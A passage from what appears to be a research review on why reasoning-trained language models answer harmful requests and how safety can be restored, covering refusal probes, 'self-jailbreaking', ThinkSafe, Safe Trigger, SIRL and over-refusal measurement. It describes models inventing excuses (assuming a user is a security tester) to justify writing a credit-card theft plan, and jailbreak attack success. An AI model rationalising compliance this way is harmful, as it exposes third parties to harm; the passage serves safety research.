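| OpenThinker, 7 billion | 43% → 0% | 28% → 0% | 93% → 91% |

In a separate test, the trained models refused at most 4% of harmless requests that sound harmful. SafeReAct also reduced a medical model's harmful answers on JailbreakBench from 66% to 6%, though the model's score on medical questions fell by three percentage points.

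The evidence for masking is much weaker because the pruning experiment is biased towards the result it is meant to test. Pruning the set difference keeps the weights that matter most on harmful requests from AdvBench, which is also one of the two tests. The random control protects no particular weights, and it may not remove a similar number, since the set difference could contain anything from 10% to 40% of the weights. Li and colleagues also chose the two percentages by how safe the pruned model was on JailbreakBench, the other test. A fairer control would keep the same safety weights and remove others at random, or remove weights that matter for an unrelated ability such as translation.

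Sparing the safety weights can explain why pruning didn't damage safety, but not why harmful answers became rarer. Pruning may have made the model worse at answering in general. Instructions for something dangerous require planning and detail, and a damaged model that writes nonsense is scored as safe. Testing the pruned model on harmless requests would show whether it still distinguishes them from harmful ones, but the over-refusal check covers only the models after SafeReAct training.

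SafeReAct's success doesn't settle the matter either, because the pruned model receives a safety reminder during training. With the same reminder, the intact model might provide an equally good target. Researchers could test this by omitting the pruning and keeping everything else the same.

### Which original mechanism?

Reasoning training can mask a safety mechanism only if the model already had one. Li and colleagues write of a model's "original" safety mechanisms, but they acknowledge that DeepSeek didn't build the distilled R1 models from safety-trained ones. The distilled models' tendency to refuse may come from pretraining or from R1's answers during distillation. Either way, it wouldn't be a safety mechanism that a developer had trained into the starting model and that reasoning training then hid.

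OpenThinker is a better case because its developers started from a safety-trained Qwen chat model. SafeReAct reduced OpenThinker's harmful answers on JailbreakBench from 43% to 0%, nearly the same reduction as in the 7-billion-parameter R1 model. If SafeReAct worked by uncovering earlier safety training, it should have worked better on OpenThinker, which had more of that training. The similar results suggest either that pretraining provides enough of a tendency to refuse for SafeReAct to uncover, or that SafeReAct can produce refusals without one.

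Other experiments cast doubt on whether safety and reasoning are separate mechanisms, one on top of the other. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identified neurons that were especially active when models refused. Switching them off raised the rate of harmful answers by 13.3 percentage points on average. It also lowered mathematics accuracy by 18.2 points, compared with 7.3 points for random neurons. At least some neurons therefore seem to serve both safety and reasoning. SafeReAct's set difference would tend to spare such neurons, so its pruning result could still be correct for the others.

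In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) switched off attention heads important for reasoning in Llama 2 and Mistral chat models. A probe's accuracy on reasoning questions fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, while its accuracy at separating safe from unsafe answers stayed near 100%. This suggests that ordinary chat models don't need much reasoning to tell safe text from unsafe text. It doesn't refute masking, because these weren't reasoning models and the safety probe had almost no room to improve.

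Direct opposition between reasoning and safety also seems too weak to explain such large effects. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* reports an average absolute cosine of about 0.13 between the reasoning and safety directions. Squaring this gives 0.017, so less than 2% of the squared length of a move towards better reasoning lies along the safety direction. Small changes can add up over a long training run, but most of the change that reasoning training makes to activations must be in other directions.

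### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, place the failure at the end of the reasoning. They trained a probe to estimate the probability that a model will refuse, given its activations h at one token:

P(refusal | h) = σ(wᵀh + b)

The probe learns the vector w and the number b, and σ converts the result to a probability. The training examples came from the last layer at the final token before the answer. In half of them, the model had refused a harmful request from AdvBench, and in the other half it had answered a harmless request from a general chat dataset. The probe was more than 95% accurate on examples held back from training.

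The researchers then applied the probe to every token of the reasoning. In models with poor safety, the refusal score rose, stayed high for most of the reasoning, and fell sharply at the last few tokens, which are the fixed text that closes the reasoning and opens the answer. Yin and colleagues call this the *refusal cliff*. Before the drop, the scores were about as high as in safer models from the same families, which had little or no drop. They conclude that the unsafe models intend to refuse until something suppresses the intention.

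To find out what does this, they examined the attention heads at the closing tokens. For each head, they calculated its contribution Δh to the model's activations, with the other heads in its layer set to zero, and put it through the probe without the final conversion to a probability:

s = wᵀΔh + b

A small number of attention heads strongly lowered the refusal score, pushing the model towards compliance. When the researchers switched off the most suppressive 3% of heads, the attack success rate fell below 10%, compared with more than 30% on JailbreakBench for the intact R1 models. The refusal score more than doubled when they switched off 10% of heads, but they didn't switch off that many when generating answers because the model might have stopped writing coherently.

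They also used the cliff to choose training examples. For each of 40,000 examples, they subtracted the final refusal score from the highest score during reasoning, then trained on the 700 with the largest drop.

| Training examples | Harmful answers, 8 billion parameters | Harmful answers, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 700 with the largest drop | 5.0% | 3.0% |

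So 1.75% of the data provided most of the benefit. A random 700 examples might have done nearly as well, though, so this doesn't show that the cliff identifies especially useful ones. Yin and colleagues compared their selection with keyword filtering and a judge model's choices, but both of those kept thousands of examples.

### Intention or topic?

Every refused request in the probe's training data was harmful and every answered request was harmless, so a probe that detected only harmful subject matter would classify them as accurately as one that detected an intention to refuse. The high scores during reasoning might therefore mean that the model is thinking about something harmful without intending to refuse.

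Probes can learn something shallower than harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests and got at least 98% accuracy on data similar to their training data. On harmful requests from HarmBench, which the probes hadn't trained on, accuracy was between 0% and 30.5%. The researchers also replaced the dangerous part of harmful requests while keeping the phrasing, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. Yin and colleagues' probe did transfer to harmful requests from JailbreakBench, so it probably isn't as fragile, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a probe trained to detect harm is detecting harm itself.

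The drop in the probe's score at the end of the reasoning is fairly good evidence that the model is about to comply. The probe was trained on activations from that same position. If it detected only the topic there, a harmful request should still score high when the model is about to comply. Instead, the activations look more like those before an answer to a harmless request. The high score earlier in the reasoning is more doubtful, because the probe was not trained on tokens from the middle of the reasoning.

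A better probe would compare harmful requests that a model refuses with harmful requests that it answers. Yan and colleagues made one for Qwen3-4B, along with a second probe that compared harmful and harmless requests. In the model's activations during reasoning, harmful requests were easy to separate from harmless ones, but the harmful requests it would refuse overlapped with those it would answer. This is what we would expect if Yin and colleagues' high scores reflected the topic of the requests rather than an intention to refuse. The comparison isn't exact, because Qwen3's reasoning models had little or no cliff, so someone should repeat the experiment on the distilled R1 models.

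The head experiment is stronger evidence for late suppression than the probe scores because it changed the models' answers. It would be more convincing with the refusal rate on harmless requests and a comparison with randomly chosen heads. Even if the heads cause compliance, they might only be passing on a decision the model made earlier. Yin and colleagues found that cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common. The closing tokens were still there, so the content of the reasoning must contribute to the drop at the end.

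### Models that talk themselves into it

*Self-Jailbreaking*, by Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach, describes how a model's reasoning can lead it to comply with a request it has recognised as harmful. In one example, a user asks how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. The model reasons that this is a serious crime, then that the user may be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the request indicates this. It then writes the plan. Other excuses are that the request is fictional, educational, legal in some places, or likely to do some good.

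Yong and Bach call this *self-jailbreaking*, since the model uses on itself the sort of argument that people use to get around its safety training. They found it in models trained on harmless mathematics, science or programming problems. The starting models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of harmful requests, while the reasoning models did so for between 60% and 95%. The comparison may be misleading for the distilled R1 models, whose real starting points had no safety training. It is sound for the s1.1 models, which come from safety-trained Qwen chat models and became unsafe after training on only 1,000 reasoning examples. Yong and Bach searched those examples for common excuses, such as "maybe the user", and found none.

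In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the reasoning also stated correctly that the request was harmful or illegal. This is evidence against In and colleagues' view that reasoning models comply because they don't activate what they know about harm. In these cases, the reasoning identified the harm and then justified complying anyway. Yong and Bach also asked three reasoning models to classify the requests, and the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. That test is less informative because it included no harmless requests.

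To find out whether the excuses affect the model, Yong and Bach extracted one direction for compliance and another for perceived harmfulness. They took 102 excuses and regenerated each one until the model wrote a sentence that wasn't an excuse, leaving the earlier reasoning unchanged. The table shows the average change in activations along each direction.

| Sentence | Compliance | Perceived harmfulness |
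|---|---|---|
| Excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Replacement | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The excuses changed the model's internal state, and steering the model back towards perceiving harm immediately after an excuse made it refuse more often. But neither result shows how many harmful answers the excuses caused. The replacement experiment measured activations rather than final answers, and steering the model to see a request as more harmful could produce a refusal even if something other than the excuse had caused it to comply.

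Other results from Yong and Bach suggest that excuses are only part of the cause. Self-jailbreaking appeared in roughly 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model, so many attacks succeeded without it. The 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model also leaned strongly towards compliance at the last token of the request, while the Qwen model it was trained from leaned strongly the other way. Reasoning training had therefore made the model more inclined to comply even before it wrote any reasoning.

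Yong and Bach then retrained s1.1 with 50 safety examples added to its reasoning data. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, but about 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse. The retrained model could refuse even after suggesting that the user might be writing a story. An excuse probably matters most when the model is already inclined to help.

Yan and colleagues' training experiments suggest that the content of reasoning contributes to harmful compliance. Training on mathematics problems with worked reasoning raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of 5.27 percentage points. When the researchers kept the same problems but trained the models only to copy earlier text, the rate hardly changed (−0.05 points), so further training on mathematical text alone doesn't explain the increase.

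They also edited the worked solutions to include lazy habits of thought, such as looking for confirmation of a first idea instead of checking it. All eight models became less safe after training on these. Training on solutions with the habits edited out, and with reasoning of similar length, made five of the eight safer than before. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of masking, which predicts that strengthening a model's reasoning will weaken its safety whatever the reasoning is like. Rationalisation fits the results better, because a model that learns to look for support for its first idea could do the same when that idea is to help.

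### Telling the explanations apart

Many popular tests can't distinguish between the three explanations. Yan and colleagues reported that Qwen3-32B gave harmful answers to 23.1% of harmful requests with reasoning turned on and 7.6% with it turned off. All three explanations predict this difference. Under masking, the reasoning mechanism is less active when reasoning is off. Under late suppression, the closing tokens have less reasoning to draw on, and under rationalisation, the model has no reasoning in which to make excuses for complying. All three are also consistent with improvement after a little safety training.

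Comparing the safety of a model's reasoning with that of its answer also doesn't settle whether late suppression or rationalisation explains compliance. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) scored both for 15 reasoning models. In some "escape" cases, harmless-looking reasoning led to an unsafe answer, as late suppression would predict. But rationalisation could produce the same pattern, because an excuse about writing a story also looks harmless. On average, the reasoning was slightly more harmful than the answer in every model, so a late shift towards harm can't be the general rule.

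Hu and colleagues trained models to reason about safety and found that the reasoning and the answer disagreed in about 15% of the models' failures. Some of those failures paired bad reasoning with a safe answer, so the models reasoned correctly towards refusal and then answered unsafely in an even smaller share. Late suppression is therefore unlikely to explain most failures in those models, unless the intention to refuse exists only in the activations and not in the written reasoning.

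More useful experiments would be ones where the explanations predict different results:

| Experiment | Masking | Late suppression | Rationalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace each excuse, then let the model finish | Still complies | Still complies | Refuses more |
| On harmful requests the model will answer, track a probe trained only on harmful requests | Low refusal score throughout | High until the closing tokens | Falls after each excuse |
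| Switch off reasoning weights or translation weights, sparing safety weights in both cases | Only the first restores refusals | No clear difference | The first may help, by preventing excuses |

To finish the excuse experiment, Yong and Bach would only need to let the model continue from the replaced sentence and compare its answers with the originals.

The probe experiment could also show that rationalisation and late suppression are parts of the same process. If the refusal score falls a little after each excuse and then sharply at the end, the attention heads at the closing tokens might be combining the excuses into a decision to comply. Late suppression would then be the mechanism by which rationalisation leads to compliance. Researchers could check this by looking at which earlier sentences the suppressive heads attend to.

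To test whether reasoning training masks earlier safety training, a researcher could give the same reasoning training to a base model and to a safety-trained chat model built from it, then prune both in the same way. If pruning uncovers the earlier safety training, the chat model should recover many more refusals than the base model while still answering harmless requests. If both recover equally, the refusals must come from something they share, such as pretraining, the reasoning data or the pruning itself.

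## Does eliciting safety work better than supplying it?

A fair comparison would train the same model twice on the same requests, changing only where the safe answers come from, and then measure harmful answers, refusals of harmless requests, lost ability and cost. The few experiments that come close suggest that a model keeps more of its reasoning ability when it learns from its own answers, but that another model's answers can make it safer.

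The four methods explained here use less outside input than R1-ACT, whose harmfulness assessments came from GPT-4o, but none of them relies on the model alone.

### Training a model on its own refusals

*ThinkSafe* has a model write its own safety training data:

1. Freeze a copy of the model.
2. Give the copy harmful requests, each with an instruction saying that the request is harmful and that the model should refuse it.
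3. Give the copy harmless requests without any instruction.
4. Discard every response that Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, judges unsafe.
5. Fine-tune the model on the remaining requests and responses, leaving out the instruction.

The model thus learns to write, without being told to, the kind of reasoning it wrote when told to refuse.

The argument for this method is that a model's own responses should change it least. Let p be the model's probability distribution over responses to a request, and α the probability that the filter accepts a response. Let p⁺ be the distribution that remains after removing the rejected responses and rescaling the others. For any distribution r that contains only accepted responses:

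KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

The first term is the unavoidable change from giving up unsafe answers. The second is zero only if r equals p⁺, so p⁺ is the safe target closest to the original model.

Suppose a model answers a request harmfully 60% of the time, refuses briefly 30%, and refuses with a long explanation 10%. Removing the harmful answers leaves 75% brief refusals and 25% long ones, at a divergence from the original model of −log 0.4 = 0.92. A teacher that always refuses with a long explanation is just as safe, but its divergence is −log 0.1 = 2.30, and the extra 1.39 comes entirely from the change in style.

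ThinkSafe doesn't quite use p⁺, because the instruction affects which refusals the model writes. If the instruction made the model always explain at length, the model's own data would be as far from its normal behaviour as the teacher's. The proof therefore assumes that the instruction distorts the model's responses less than a teacher's data would. ThinkSafe also acknowledges that a small divergence doesn't guarantee good reasoning afterwards.

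ThinkSafe found that the model predicted its own data more easily than data written by a larger teacher. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it was 1.55 on ThinkSafe's data and 7.35 on the teacher-written data from STAR-1.

### Self-written and teacher-written data compared

ThinkSafe reduced the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's harmful answers on HarmBench from 38.2% to 9.6%, and its average reasoning score rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. Refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, rose from 0.8% to 2.8%.

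The researchers also averaged each model's rate of refusing harmless XSTest requests with its rates of harmful answers on three tests. ThinkSafe had the best (lowest) average for six of the seven models in the main experiments. STAR-1 did better on the 8-billion-parameter R1 model because it led to fewer harmful answers, but that version refused 12.0% of the harmless requests, compared with 1.6% for ThinkSafe, and lost more reasoning ability.

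These results don't isolate the effect of who wrote the data, because STAR-1 used 1,000 examples while ThinkSafe drew on the much larger set of prompts from SafeChain. A third method, SafePath, trains a model to begin its reasoning with "Let's think about safety first" and normally uses 400 examples. When the researchers gave SafePath the same prompts as ThinkSafe, its average for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 20.7% to 11.5%, compared with 4.5% for ThinkSafe. More than half the original gap therefore came from the choice or number of prompts. The researchers did not run the same test on STAR-1.

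SafeChain uses the same prompts as ThinkSafe, but its teacher was not instructed to refuse. A better comparison comes from an experiment in which two models of similar size wrote training data under the same instruction, then trained on each other's data. Qwen3's data made both R1 models considerably safer than their own data did. It reduced the smallest R1 model's average harmfulness by 14.3 percentage points, compared with 8.0 points for the model's own data. For a 7-billion-parameter R1 model, the reductions were about 25 and 14 points.

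It also damaged their reasoning. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost the most, dropping 22.6 points to about 42% after training on R1's data. The R1 model itself scored 54%, so copying a weaker reasoner can't explain the whole loss. The mismatch between the two models probably matters too, as expected from the divergence argument.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate comparison on five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The comparison used SafeChain's prompts throughout and trained all the weights, whereas ThinkSafe used LoRA. It also included the paper's own method, which is *on-policy*, meaning that the model learns from responses it writes during training. At each token, the model learns to match the probabilities given by a frozen copy of itself that can see a safety instruction.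 The table shows averages over the five models. WildBenign is the harmless part of WildJailbreak.

| Training | Harmful requests answered | XSTest refused | WildBenign refused | Reasoning and coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 68.3% |
| Teacher's data (SafeChain) | 41.3% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Own data (ThinkSafe) | 17.2% | 2.0% | 17.7% | 64.8% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 12.5% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 67.9% |

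Training on the model's own data preserved only one point more ability than training on the teacher's data, so LoRA may partly explain ThinkSafe's better results in its original experiments. On-policy training preserved nearly all of the models' ability.

Both self-training methods led models to refuse harmless requests much more often than their XSTest results indicate. ThinkSafe's models refused at most 5.1% of XSTest prompts but between 7.6% and 27.0% of WildBenign prompts. SafeChain's models rarely refused harmless requests, but they answered 41% of harmful ones.

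Other studies support the claim about ability more than the claim about safety. When *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) removed self-generated examples from its teacher's training, safety stayed about the same, but nearly all the general ability scores fell. In *STAR-S* (2026), a model taught itself to reason about written safety rules. Fine-tuning on the reasoning of three more advanced models given the same rules led to similar or slightly worse safety. A teacher's ability may matter too, since Pathmanathan and Huang found that small teachers caused larger students to lose more general ability.

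### What ThinkSafe takes from outside

The need for an outside filter is a smaller problem for larger models. Llama Guard rejected 12.9% of the smallest R1 model's responses to harmful requests, but less than 0.5% of those from the 8-billion-parameter models. Larger models could probably do without the filter, though the researchers didn't test this.

Llama Guard also judged the harmful answers in the final tests, so any kind of harm it misses could enter the training data and not show up in the results. Filtering with a different classifier barely changed the scores, which makes this less worrying, although two classifiers can miss the same harms.

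The more important outside help is that ThinkSafe tells the model which requests are harmful, so the model never has to decide this while writing its training data. ThinkSafe also tested instructions that asked the smallest Qwen3 model to evaluate a request's risks or examine its intent before refusing. The resulting models were less safe than those trained with the plain instruction to refuse, which is some evidence against the view that a model mainly needs to think about harm.

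ThinkSafe also assumes that earlier alignment left the model with safety knowledge to draw on. The researchers warn that a base model without safety training might still need a teacher. Their results therefore concern reviving or strengthening safety in post-trained models, and provide little evidence about whether pretraining alone would have been enough.

### Having a model review its own reasoning

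A model that misses a danger while reasoning about a request may detect it when it rereads that reasoning. Miao, Li and colleagues (2026) use this in a method called Safe Trigger, described in *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;*. The model first reasons about a request as usual. The researchers then show it both the request and the reasoning, and ask whether the request is risky, whether the reasoning took the risk into account, and how the final answer should respond. The model writes this review and a new answer.

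Each training example for a harmful request contains the original reasoning, the review and the new answer. Examples for ordinary requests have no review, so that the model learns to write one only when needed. Miao and colleagues used 10,000 ordinary requests, 10,000 openly harmful ones and 10,000 disguised ones.

A second stage uses preference training on another 20,000 disguised harmful requests. The model writes four responses to each, which receive these scores:

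| Final answer | Review | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Yes | a + T + S |
| Safe | No | b |
| Harmful | Yes | c |
| Harmful | No | 0 |

T is 1 if the original reasoning considered safety sufficiently, and S is 1 if the review is thorough; each is 0 otherwise. The constants satisfy a > b > c, so a safe answer always scores higher than a harmful one, and a review raises the score of either. If the scores of the best and worst responses differ by at least a set amount, the researchers train the model to prefer the best.

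Rewarding the review separately could teach the model to prefer a harmful answer with a review to a harmful answer without one, because four harmful answers could still produce a training pair if c is large enough.

The next table averages results over four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The harmful requests are undisguised.

| Training | Harmful requests answered | XSTest refused | General ability |
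|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 3.5% | 76.5% |
| STAR-1 | 10.3% | 5.1% | 74.2% |
| SafePath | 10.7% | 7.0% | 73.5% |
| Safe Trigger, first stage | 5.7% | 4.2% | 76.5% |
| Safe Trigger, both stages | 3.6% | 3.6% | 76.4% |

SafePath's ability score is the average of its separate results. Miao and colleagues' summary gives 68.4%, which doesn't match them.

Safe Trigger did best on both kinds of error and lost almost no ability. But it used 50,000 requests, while STAR-1 used 1,000, so the comparison can't show that self-review works better than a teacher's reasoning. The comparison also relied on XSTest alone to detect refusals of harmless requests, and XSTest missed most of ThinkSafe's.

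### How much did the models recognise?

Miao and colleagues say that the rate at which models recognised risk on review consistently exceeded the attack success rate. But their own figures show that on WildJailbreak, the 8-billion-parameter R1 model answered 49.90% of requests harmfully and recognised the risk in only 44.79% of cases.

Comparing the attack success rate with the recognition rate would mean little, because the first is a share of all requests and the second is a share of only those the model had already answered harmfully. Qwen3 answered just one of XSTest's 200 harmful requests harmfully, so its 100% recognition rate on them is based on a single case.

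On WildJailbreak, the R1 model answered 49.90% of requests harmfully and failed to recognise 55.21% of those as harmful, so 27.6% of all requests were both unrecognised and answered harmfully. If training only made the model act on what it already recognised, the rate of harmful answers couldn't fall below about 27.6%. The table gives the same figure for the other tests, including HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests.

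| Test | Harmful answers before training | Harmful and unrecognised | After first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 35.2% | 6.3% | 9.6% | 4.4% |
| HEx-PHI | 44.0% | 13.3% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| XSTest, harmful part | 20.0% | 2.5% | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| WildJailbreak | 49.9% | 27.6% | 30.0% | 17.8% |

After the first stage, the rate of harmful answers was still above the unrecognised share on every test, as we would expect if training on reviews elicited most of the model's existing recognition. On WildJailbreak, the rate fell far below that share after the second stage, so preference training probably improved the model's recognition or taught it to refuse without recognising the risk. A better review prompt might also have revealed more recognition at the start.

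The recognition test included no harmless requests, so the rates measure how often the models flagged harmful requests, not how well they could tell them from harmless ones.

### Rewarding confidence

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *SAFETY INSTINCTS* that aligned models choose their words with more confidence when refusing than when giving a harmful answer. Their method, SIRL, rewards that confidence during training and uses no teacher's answers, human ratings or safety classifier.

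It measures confidence by *entropy*, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one token and high when it spreads the probability over many. For a response of T tokens, the average entropy is:

H = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ Pₜ(v) log Pₜ(v)

Pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at position t. The reward is r = −H. The table gives three invented responses. For simplicity, each has the same probabilities at every position.

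| Response | Token probabilities | Entropy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident refusal | 97%, 3% | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| Hesitant harmful answer | 50%, 30%, 20% | 1.03 | −1.03 |
| Confident harmful answer | 99%, 1% | 0.06 | −0.06 |

The refusal gets a higher reward than the hesitant harmful answer, so training makes refusal more likely. But the confident harmful answer gets the highest reward, so training that compared it with the refusal would make the harmful answer more likely.

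The last two rewards differ only slightly, but SIRL standardises rewards within each group of responses, as DeepSeek-AI did for R1-Zero. In a group of two, the response with the higher reward always gets +1 and the other gets −1, however small the difference. Training therefore pushes the model towards the confident harmful answer as strongly as it pushes it away from the hesitant one.

In real models, the reward favours safe responses on average. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model had an average entropy of 0.48 for safe responses and 1.16 for harmful ones. Across four models, the gap between the averages was 0.58 to 1.02 standard deviations. If the entropies are roughly normally distributed, a model is more confident in a randomly chosen safe response than in a randomly chosen harmful one about 66% to 76% of the time.

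Across 20 kinds of attack, SIRL reduced the Llama model's average attack success rate from 15.7% to 0.9%. Preference training on labelled pairs reduced it to 1.8%, and fine-tuning on human-approved safe responses reduced it only to 11.7%. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 49.0% to 51.2% with SIRL but fell to 46.4% with preference training.

A control experiment supports the role of entropy. When Shen and colleagues rewarded *high* entropy, the attack success rate rose to 27.9%. Random rewards left it almost unchanged.

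But low entropy may mostly reflect familiar wording. Shen and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models confident by having them practise refusals repeatedly. A stock apology is predictable even when the request is harmless, so rewarding predictability could easily increase over-refusal. They acknowledge that longer training made models refuse some harmless questions, and they stopped after 30 steps to limit this. They didn't test harmless requests that sound harmful, so the size of the problem is unknown.

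SIRL's prompts have no labels, but they come from a dataset made for safety training, and the starting models had already learned to refuse. The results are good evidence that a developer can strengthen existing refusals without labelled data. Using the same reward on a model that confidently gives harmful answers would be a mistake.

### Reviving a refusal partway through an answer

*Any-Depth Alignment* leaves the model's weights unchanged and intervenes while the model is generating a response. In chat models, a special marker starts each of the model's turns, and safety training most often teaches refusal at that point. The method inserts this marker again partway through the response.

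In the simpler version, the system pauses at intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and makes a temporary copy of the conversation. It adds the marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system shows the refusal to the user and stops the original response. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original response.

The second version uses a probe to read the model's activations at the inserted marker, and stops the response if the probe detects harm. The researchers trained the probe on 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations.

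Both versions were tested on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model whose response already contained 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The ranges in the table cover four sets of harmful requests.

| Protection | Harmful answers stopped | False alarms on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Training to recover from harmful openings | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
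| Marker and a new continuation | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Marker and probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |
| Separate classifier (IBM's Granite Guardian) | 95.6–99.6% | 8.6% |

The false alarm rates aren't fully comparable, because the rates for the added checks include only the checks' own alarms. Someone using the model with the probe could still encounter the model's own refusals (14.0%).

Only the first version is clearly elicitation. It uses no labelled examples, and the model itself refuses. The second is closer to the external classifiers that other developers place around their models, because the system enforces the decision of a probe trained on labelled conversations.

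The two versions differ most on models that are poor at refusing. For a distilled R1 model, inserting the marker worked less well, but the probe still detected nearly all the harmful answers. This suggests that the model's activations contained plenty of information about harm, but its disposition to refuse was weak. A developer can use that information to stop an answer, but doing so doesn't make refusal a latent behaviour of the model.

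### What each approach costs

Generating data once takes much less compute than generating it throughout training. ThinkSafe compared three methods and a variant of its own on the smallest Qwen3 model, using the same hardware. The variant penalises changes to the model's predictions on harmless requests. "Combined error" is the average of three harmful-answer rates and the XSTest refusal rate, so lower is better.

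| Method | Time | Combined error | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | 3.1 hours | 29.7% | 44.0% |
| ThinkSafe with penalty | 3.5 hours | 26.4% | 45.5% |
| Reinforcement learning scored by Llama Guard | 21.3 hours | 37.0% | 45.7% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 37.2 hours | 28.9% | 45.7% |

The variant did about as well as on-policy self-distillation in less than a tenth of the time. Fu and colleagues' version of self-distillation might have done better, because they chose its instruction more carefully. They wrote 30 candidates and picked the one that turned the most unsafe responses into safe ones. The instructions they used to check this approach had success rates from 9% to 78%, and those with higher rates led to safer models after training.

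On-policy training also wastes much of its computation. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *EOPSA* that once a model has written a long stretch of unsafe text, even its copy with the safety instruction often fails to recover. Training on the later tokens then teaches the model little about safety. They also found that about 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the difference between the model and its copy, and that 71% of those tokens were unrelated to safety. Many differed only in punctuation or phrasing.

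Liu and colleagues therefore start with short responses, lengthen them as the copy becomes better at recovering, and train only on the safety-related tokens, about 2% of the total. This roughly halved the computation for writing responses, and the models became safer and kept more reasoning ability than with training on every token. However, the method needs some new outside help, because another language model has to pick out the safety-related vocabulary for each family of models.

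These timings don't account for the fact that teacher-written data can be reused. A developer can train any number of models on SafeChain's 40,000 existing examples without running a teacher, whereas ThinkSafe requires each model to generate its own data. Generating the data took only 27 minutes for the smallest Qwen3 model, but it would take longer for a large reasoning model.

Most of these comparisons involve models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and automatic judges scored the answers. ThinkSafe also worked on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reducing the combined error from 19.7% to 5.6% without weakening its reasoning. However, the researchers didn't run STAR-1 or the data exchange at that size.

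Extending the data exchange would be the most useful next experiment. Researchers could give a large model and a teacher the same requests and refusal instruction, then train one copy of the large model on its own answers and another on the teacher's, with equal amounts of data and computing time. They should test the copies on WildBenign as well as XSTest, and have people check a sample of the judges' decisions. A third copy could train on the teacher's answers after the large model rewrote them in its own words. If this copy kept its reasoning ability and became as safe as the one trained on the teacher's original answers, developers could combine the advantages of both approaches.

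## Does elicited safety hold when the prompt changes?

If a reminder to consider harm makes a model refuse harmful requests, the model is capable of refusing them. But its developer also needs it to refuse without the reminder, and when something else in the prompt encourages it to comply. Training can make a model show a behaviour only when a particular prompt is present.

A fair test of robustness keeps the harm fixed and changes one other thing at a time. Suppose a user wants to read a colleague's private email. A tester could vary:

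- the wording, from blunt to indirect
- the language of the request
- the role, for example by having the user claim to run the office's IT
- the history, so that the model appears to have helped with earlier steps
- the form of the response, by asking for instructions or by giving the model a tool that opens the mailbox

Each version also needs a harmless counterpart, such as a user trying to get back into their own account, to check for over-refusal.

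Most research on these changes used models with ordinary safety training, not models trained with R1-ACT or ThinkSafe, so it is only indirect evidence about how well those methods would hold up.

### What a safety prompt changes

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated two possible effects of a safety prompt. It may help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may only make the model readier to refuse. They used two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals. If H is the share of harmful requests a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones:

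d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A higher d′ means the model's refusals separate the two kinds of request better, and a lower c means the model refuses more readily.

Suppose a model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones, so d′ is 2 and c is 0. A cautious prompt raises these rates to 93% and 31%, which lowers c to −0.5 but leaves d′ at 2. The model now looks safer on a test with only harmful requests, although it is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

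Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. The kind of prompt accounted for 29% of the variation in c that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% for d′. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt emphasised refusing rather than answering, and the average c fell from 0.553 to 0.302. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, that drop means refusing about 82% of harmful requests instead of 74%, and 7% of harmless ones instead of 4%. More detailed prompts also increased refusals without reliably improving d′.

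These results fit poorly with the view that a cue activates unused knowledge of harm, because the model's refusals should then follow harm more closely and d′ should rise. However, Gupta and Tanwisuth counted clarifying questions and safe alternatives as failures to refuse, so a prompt that led a model to handle harmful requests well in these ways would lower d′. They also tested the three commercial models on only 28 to 30 requests each.

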